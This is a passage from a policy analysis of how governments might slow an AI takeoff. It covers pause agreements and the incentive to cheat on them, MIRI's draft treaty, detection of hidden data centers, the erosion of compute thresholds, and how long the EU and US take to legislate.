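With no rival, the lag lowers the probability from 75% to 68%, and the ceiling lowers it to 65%. With a rival, both raise it, because they delay the leader late in the takeoff. The follower then nearly catches up when models are already highly capable, and two countries run very dangerous models at once. A rule that gives a government more time late in the takeoff can therefore be the wrong one if it has a close rival.

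The results depend heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by defending against its models. If it can't, none of these rules brings the probability below 86%. The simulation also fixes the follower's behavior in advance, whereas the AI Futures Project hopes that China might respond to American restraint with restraint of its own.

Better security would also give the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens Gan's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as tighter limits on hardware might, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

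### The clock on an agreement

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each has to worry that the other is continuing in secret. The danger depends on how long a country has to respond before a cheating rival overtakes it. In Gan's model, this time shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap stays the same. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later has more compute from its first day. The follower would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months after two.

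Gan combines this with a simple game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. Monitoring finds a secret program at an average rate of m times a month. If the other country has w months to respond, cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

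Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the burden of policing the agreement exceeds its benefit to the members.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
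|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat, and the time to respond to it shrinks as well | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

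Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the 36-month pause was due to end.

These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and assumed that findings are always true. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader would still finish its takeoff first in the same calibration. Finally, Gan assumes that governments think a race is less dangerous than it is in the main scenario. If they believed that scenario, the leader would at first rather let a cheater advance than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If China's own research is as strong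 as its compute suggests, its catch-up time is about seven months, which is barely enough for an agreement to begin.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, because it comes from the growth of compute. If both countries also froze their compute, the follower's catch-up time would stay at twelve months throughout the pause. Plan A's pause at top-expert-dominating AI is supposed to last five years, so it would need such a freeze, much cheaper monitoring or some other safeguard.

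### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting progress toward superintelligence for decades if necessary, published a draft treaty that would start with the United States and China as members. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

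Members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training across scattered sites. People could keep using existing models. An international technical body would inspect facilities and update the thresholds, subject to an American or Chinese veto. A member could leave with a year's notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. As a last resort, the draft allows members to attack facilities where superintelligence is being developed.

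Scher and colleagues thought the plan was technically workable if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will to do so did not exist. The draft would allow the stock of chips to keep growing, so Gan's clock would still run, though the limits on chip research should slow it.

The draft is also the most detailed answer to the claim that development will move abroad. Scher and colleagues partly accept that claim. They expect that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would take about two years to catch up to where the US and China had halted. In a post on countries that don't join, MIRI worries that even a few researchers moving to such countries could help them a great deal, because so few people can advance the frontier. Its draft would therefore forbid members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere.

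Moving researchers is much easier than moving the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A coalition that included the United States, China and their main partners could keep most new chips from other countries. Relocation is therefore a serious objection to rules in one country, but a weaker one to rules that the chip-producing countries share.

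Without a treaty, countries might slow each other by threatening sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that this arrangement would be stable, because each country would have to be able to see its rivals' projects and interfere with them.

### Finding hidden data centers

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two feasible because inspectors can shut down a facility if they can't tell what it is doing, and only a few companies make the essential parts of an AI chip.

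Finding hidden chips is harder. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more. This estimate rests on a single public study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if a government actively hid it.

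A site of that size could easily break MIRI's rules. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days. A takeoff would take far longer. Suppose a leading developer has the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about the size of the largest AI data center, and uses half of them for research. Suppose also that a hidden project already has an Automated Coder, perhaps a stolen one, and never gets more chips. Gan's equation then gives these lengths for its takeoff, depending on how strongly progress responds to compute (ε):

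| Size of the hidden site (H100-equivalents) | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10,000 | 20 years | 5.5 years |

If the rules allow the leading developer to use 5% of its compute for capability research, it starts with 60,000 chips for that work. The larger hidden site would be about 1.3 times as fast at equal capability, but the developer's growing compute would overcome that advantage within five months. The smaller site would run at 40% of the developer's pace from the start. Compute floors can therefore work even if some hidden projects exist. A complete halt is more vulnerable, because any project that continues will eventually pass the halted developers. Even then, these estimates suggest that a hidden site would need years to do so, giving investigators time to find it.

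Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A secret project currently needs chips and rare experts, who might reveal it, but it will need only chips once AI can do the research. Scher reviews 28 ways to check compliance and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which governments could use without new inventions, to be the most useful against secret projects.

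Methods for checking what known chips are doing still need a lot of development. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centers. It would record network traffic and rerun some of the work on trusted machines to confirm that the operator had described it honestly. A related post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that totals, such as the number of operations used in training, are not enough to expose secret development. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first of its kind. IFP wants the American government and industry to build a fully verifiable data center as a test.

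### How fast thresholds go out of date

Algorithms are improving about threefold a year, so Scher and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold could last only a few years unless governments also limited research. Progress can also come suddenly. The Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

A ban on research would slow this erosion but not stop it, because many innovations need little compute, as Barnett found. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, as in Gan's calibration, a tenth of the effort would still give about a third of the pace. The table shows how long it would take for the compute a model needs to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^24, the level at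 which MIRI's ban begins.

| Algorithmic progress | Time |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 4.2 years |
| Thirtyfold a year, as AI researchers might achieve in a takeoff | 1.4 years |
| Research ban that leaves 10% of the effort | 13 years |
| Research ban that leaves 1% of the effort | 42 years |

Scher's guess about effort is speculative and might be far too low if people could secretly run capable AI researchers. A ban on research is therefore much more valuable before an Automated Coder exists than after one has spread.

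Proposals also start from very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans that begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a gap equal to more than six years of progress at the usual rate. A lower limit lasts longer but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. MIRI's technical body could lower its limits in an emergency without waiting for a vote, but this would do little about hidden projects unless inspectors could also find the smaller sites covered.

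## Whether rules can take effect in time to matter

Even a limit that rivals respect and inspectors can check has no effect until it is in force. Lawmakers have to draft and pass it, an agency has to hire staff and write detailed standards, and officials then have to start enforcing it. If the takeoff ends before these steps are finished, the limit can't affect the takeoff's speed.

### The EU AI Act

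The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

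| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| White paper to proposal | 14 |
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 |
| Entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | 12 |
| Entry into force to the Commission's power to enforce those duties | 24 |
| Entry into force to high-risk duties, as first planned | 24–36 |
| Entry into force to high-risk duties, as amended | 40–48 |

The first high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal. Four 18-month takeoffs would fit into that time.

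Those duties mostly concern uses of AI, so the rules for general-purpose models are a better guide to how quickly regulation can reach frontier developers. The 2021 proposal contained no such rules. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, and they took effect 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU took that long to respond to an unexpected advance even though it already had a suitable bill in progress.

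The EU can also act faster. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law eight months later, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The fixed deadline probably helped, and postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on a new one.

### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers drafted AI bills quickly in 2026. House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a long discussion draft on June 4, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and introduced its rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes the seven weeks between them as fast for Congress on any subject. Senator Adam Schiff called for legislation on September 13 in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and had his own bill,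 the MONITOR Act, within twelve weeks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the SAFE AI Act. The table adds two proposals for outright bans.

| Proposal | Public since | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026, later revised | Sets up evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
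| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new agency has written rules |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement (Rep. Greg Casar) | November 2026, as a priority for the next Congress | Outlaws AI that builds better AI |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 (outline), December 2026 (draft text) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
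| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |

None of these is law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the president can veto what it passes. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical in June of strict requirements for companies. The FRONTIER Act's prospects have also worsened since July. Obernolte, a Republican who led the original version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

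The SAFE AI Act would affect takeoff speed most directly. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit the growth of companies' AI capabilities or the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

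The agency might not be ready even then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a similar plan for reviewing models before release. It points out that requiring pre-release review has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The plan relies on private assessors, an industry that hardly exists yet. With only about five frontier companies to cover, the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones.

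Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new agency is running and has established its rules and review process. Delays in setting up the agency would then lengthen the pause instead of leaving companies unregulated. However, the bill has to define what it bans before any agency has studied the question. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors' own descriptions imply that AI already in use has the forbidden traits. Casar's narrower ban might avoid this problem, but it would need a workable definition of self-improvement.

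A state might act sooner. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). California's last major law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect just under a year after it was introduced. On the same schedule, the moratorium could begin in January 2028, though companies could move the affected research to another state.

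### Two dated examples

Suppose the president signs the SAFE AI Act on July 1, 2027, six months into the new Congress. The 18-month wait ends on January 1, 2029. CAISI needs another six months to set a limit and begin enforcing it, so the limit takes effect on July 1, 2029. It cuts each company's research share from 50% to 10%.

If the Automated Coder arrives on that same day, the rule is in time to slow the takeoff. In Gan's calibration, the takeoff then lasts 28 months instead of 18 and ends in November 2031 instead of January 2031.

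If the Automated Coder arrives on January 1, 2028, a full-speed takeoff ends on July 1, 2029, just as the limit takes effect, so the same law, signed on the same day, does not lengthen the takeoff. If CAISI had been ready as soon as the 18-month wait ended, the limit would have applied from the takeoff's twelfth month and lengthened the takeoff to 23 months.

Both arrival dates are realistic. The AI Futures Project reports that its members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is very uncertain. The next table shows the latest date the president could sign the law and still have its limit bind on the first day of the takeoff.

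| Automated Coder arrives | If the limit binds 24 months after signing | If it binds 12 months after signing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | July 2025 (missed) | July 2026 (missed) |
| July 2028 | July 2026 (missed) | July 2027 |
| July 2029 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| July 2030 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

Congress can make a law take effect a year earlier either by passing it a year sooner or by cutting a two-year wait after passage to one year. Shortening the wait may be easier, because it depends on the bill's text and how well the agency has prepared, while passing the bill sooner depends on finding votes.

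Almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model. In the second example, that is half a year before the Automated Coder arrives. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power helps only if the Secretary learns of the danger in time, and the evaluators who might report it could still be more than a year from starting work.

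### What ten more months would give each lever

Past crises show how long different responses take. The table assumes that the warning or lawsuit comes on the first day of the takeoff, and compares an 18-month takeoff with the 28-month one that results from the lower research share. All figures are in months.

| Response | Time taken | Time left of 18 | Time left of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue law of 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed | Under 1 | 17 | 27 |
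| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after Enron's bankruptcy | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, from filing to settlement | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, after Lehman Brothers failed | 22 | None | 6 |
| Ordinary federal rule | About 48 | None | None |
| State lawsuits against tobacco companies, from first filing to settlement | 54 | None | None |

An ordinary federal rule can take years to complete. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen.

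The extra months matter least for emergency laws, which can be passed fast enough without them. Congress passed the bank rescue in 18 days, but that law mainly gave money and authority to an existing department. An emergency law on AI could be put to use as quickly only if an agency already had people who could carry it out.

Major new legislation benefits most from a longer takeoff. Dodd-Frank, which rewrote much of American financial regulation, took 22 months. A law that took as long would pass four months after the end of the shorter takeoff and six months before the end of the longer one. Even six months is little time to put such a law into effect, since Dodd-Frank left many details to agencies that were still writing rules years later.

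Ordinary rulemaking would take about two and a half more years unless officials began it before the takeoff. Agencies can skip public comment in an emergency, but courts may later overturn rules made this way.

Lawsuits vary widely in how long they take. The one over pirated books moved quickly, but it concerned something Anthropic had already done. Litigation over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill didn't reach its final Supreme Court ruling on punitive damages until 2008. A judge may need only days to order a company to stop, but somebody usually has to show an injury first, and research inside an AI company may not injure anyone until late in the takeoff. Liability is probably more useful as a rule set in advance. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could make companies more careful long before any verdict.

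Whether voters can influence the rules during a takeoff depends on when it starts and how long it lasts. A new Congress takes office every 24 months, so an 18-month takeoff that starts at a random time has a 75% chance of including a change of Congress. If the new members need six months to pass a law, the chance that they finish before the takeoff ends is 50%. Lengthening the takeoff to 28 months raises that chance to 92%.

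Public pressure can work faster on a president and companies. Schiff wrote in mid-September that experts and executives had issued warnings about AI that week. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced the order and its accord with the industry on September 29. The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 it agreed on its first deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

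If the first deadline is met, the auditors will be in place three months after the announcement. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. It is probably fast in large part because it asks companies only for things they were willing to do.

All these comparisons assume an early warning. A warning that came only halfway through the capability range would leave time for an emergency law or a court order, but not for the slower responses, even with the lower research share.

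### Powers governments already hold

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little set-up time, starting with the temporary pause the project proposes. The project lists the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, as one possible tool for controlling the supply of compute. It concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency able to compel audits may need a new law.

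Existing orders don't go nearly that far. The order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The government may have more influence in practice, since Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does.

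A president who went further without clear authority from Congress could quickly lose in court. Harry Truman seized steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. An AI company could bring a similar challenge. Using existing powers might therefore give Congress a few months to act, but those powers are a weak basis for a limit that has to last through an entire takeoff.

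### Preparing a brake before using it

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asked the United States to support an international effort to prepare for a slowdown, not to impose one immediately. The Institute for Progress identifies three claims behind the request: AI companies are close to fully automating their research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good response. It finds evidence for the first, but much less evidence on how much automation would speed up progress. It considers the other two hard to measure but serious enough to justify preparing.

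The institute proposes 23 measures, including clearer roles for federal agencies, test sites for equipment that verifies how companies use their chips, and talks with China about verification. It chose measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, even if automated research turned out to be harmless. That makes them easier to pass than a limit, but none of them would slow a takeoff until the government imposed a limit.

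The AI Futures Project would also try out the limits themselves, so that effective versions are ready for immediate use. It suggests starting with a requirement to devote 5–20% of compute to safety research, because officials need practice in deciding what companies must publish. The government could also choose individual auditors in advance and decide what access they would have. In the first dated example, this kind of preparation could eliminate the six months CAISI needs after the law takes effect.

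Congress could require similar preparation from companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This would shorten the time between deciding to stop a system and stopping it, but it wouldn't help anyone decide sooner.

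### The cost of starting early

A government that expects delays could impose its limit well before the takeoff, but an early limit mostly postpones the takeoff instead of lengthening it. The table applies Gan's equation to a limit that cuts the research share from 50% to 10% and stays in force. This requires assuming that the equation also describes the two years before the Automated Coder. All figures are in months.

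| Limit begins | Delay to the Automated Coder | Length of takeoff | Second half of the capability range | Delay to the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the Automated Coder is due | 11.4 | 19.7 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
| One year before | 8.3 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| On the first day of the takeoff | 0 | 28.2 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Six months into the takeoff | 0 | 26.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Twelve months in | 0 | 23.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
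| Fifteen months in | 0 | 21.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

The earliest limit delays the end of the takeoff the most, but it lengthens the takeoff by less than two months. Developers keep adding chips during the delay, so they start the takeoff with 3.7 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. A limit lengthens the takeoff most if it begins on the takeoff's first day.

A limit that starts six months into the takeoff still adds about four-fifths of the time it would have added from the first day. A late start even leaves more time in the second half of the range, because developers have had less time to offset the limit with new chips. The limit in the second dated example fails because it arrives 18 months late.

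Starting the limit early can still help slow institutions. Suppose an agency begins a four-year rulemaking two years before the Automated Coder is due. At full speed, the takeoff ends in month 42, six months before the rule is ready. If the limit begins on the same day as the rulemaking, the takeoff ends in month 55, seven months after the rule is ready. Postponing the takeoff helps the agency as much as lengthening it would.

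An early law may also regulate the wrong things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding tests and a government power to block releases, and he worried that the steps governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology. The EU's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which supports his point about early laws. His company would have had to follow any early rules, so he isn't a neutral judge of when they were needed.

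Some members of the AI Futures Project think strict limits would clearly be worthwhile now, while others expect them to be neutral or slightly good. They agree that the government should immediately try out moderate limits, which would set a precedent and teach officials how to run them. If the government plans to wait, they warn, it might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. But an early limit could use up some of the American lead over China.

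### Triggers written in advance

Lawmakers could avoid choosing a date by passing a limit that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. The debate, drafting and hiring would then happen before the takeoff, and companies would have to comply only if AI reached that capability. The Institute for Progress thinks the thresholds it proposes might help people with different forecasts reach a compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research enough to meet a threshold should expect the limit never to apply, and so has less reason to oppose it.

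Agreeing that AI has crossed a threshold may be harder. If Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's threshold for accelerating research, as METR thought plausible, the company took about four months to say so. A similar delay would matter little if the limit began near the start of an 18-month takeoff. With a trigger set at the halfway point, the takeoff would be over before the limit began. So the trigger should be set early enough to allow for a slow decision, and should not rely only on the company's own judgment. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could supply independent evidence if they were already working inside the companies.

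Forethought describes a trigger for a one-month American pause, during which countries would draft treaties. A panel of experts would decide whether the intelligence explosion had begun, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The threshold should come late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and AI can help with the negotiations, but before any country has become far more powerful than the rest.

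The month-long pause itself would add little time. In Gan's equation, it would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about eleven days if companies kept buying chips during the pause. Its main value would be to give governments a known event to prepare for, so officials could write most of the treaties beforehand.

Forethought accepts that the plan works best for a takeoff lasting between several months and a few years. If the takeoff were much faster, it could be nearly over before the delegates met, and if it were much slower, ordinary politics could handle it. In case the takeoff is very fast, countries could agree in advance that the pause begins automatically when the panel makes its decision. A commenter on the proposal worried that AI might meet the benchmarks without an explosion following, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while they waited for one.
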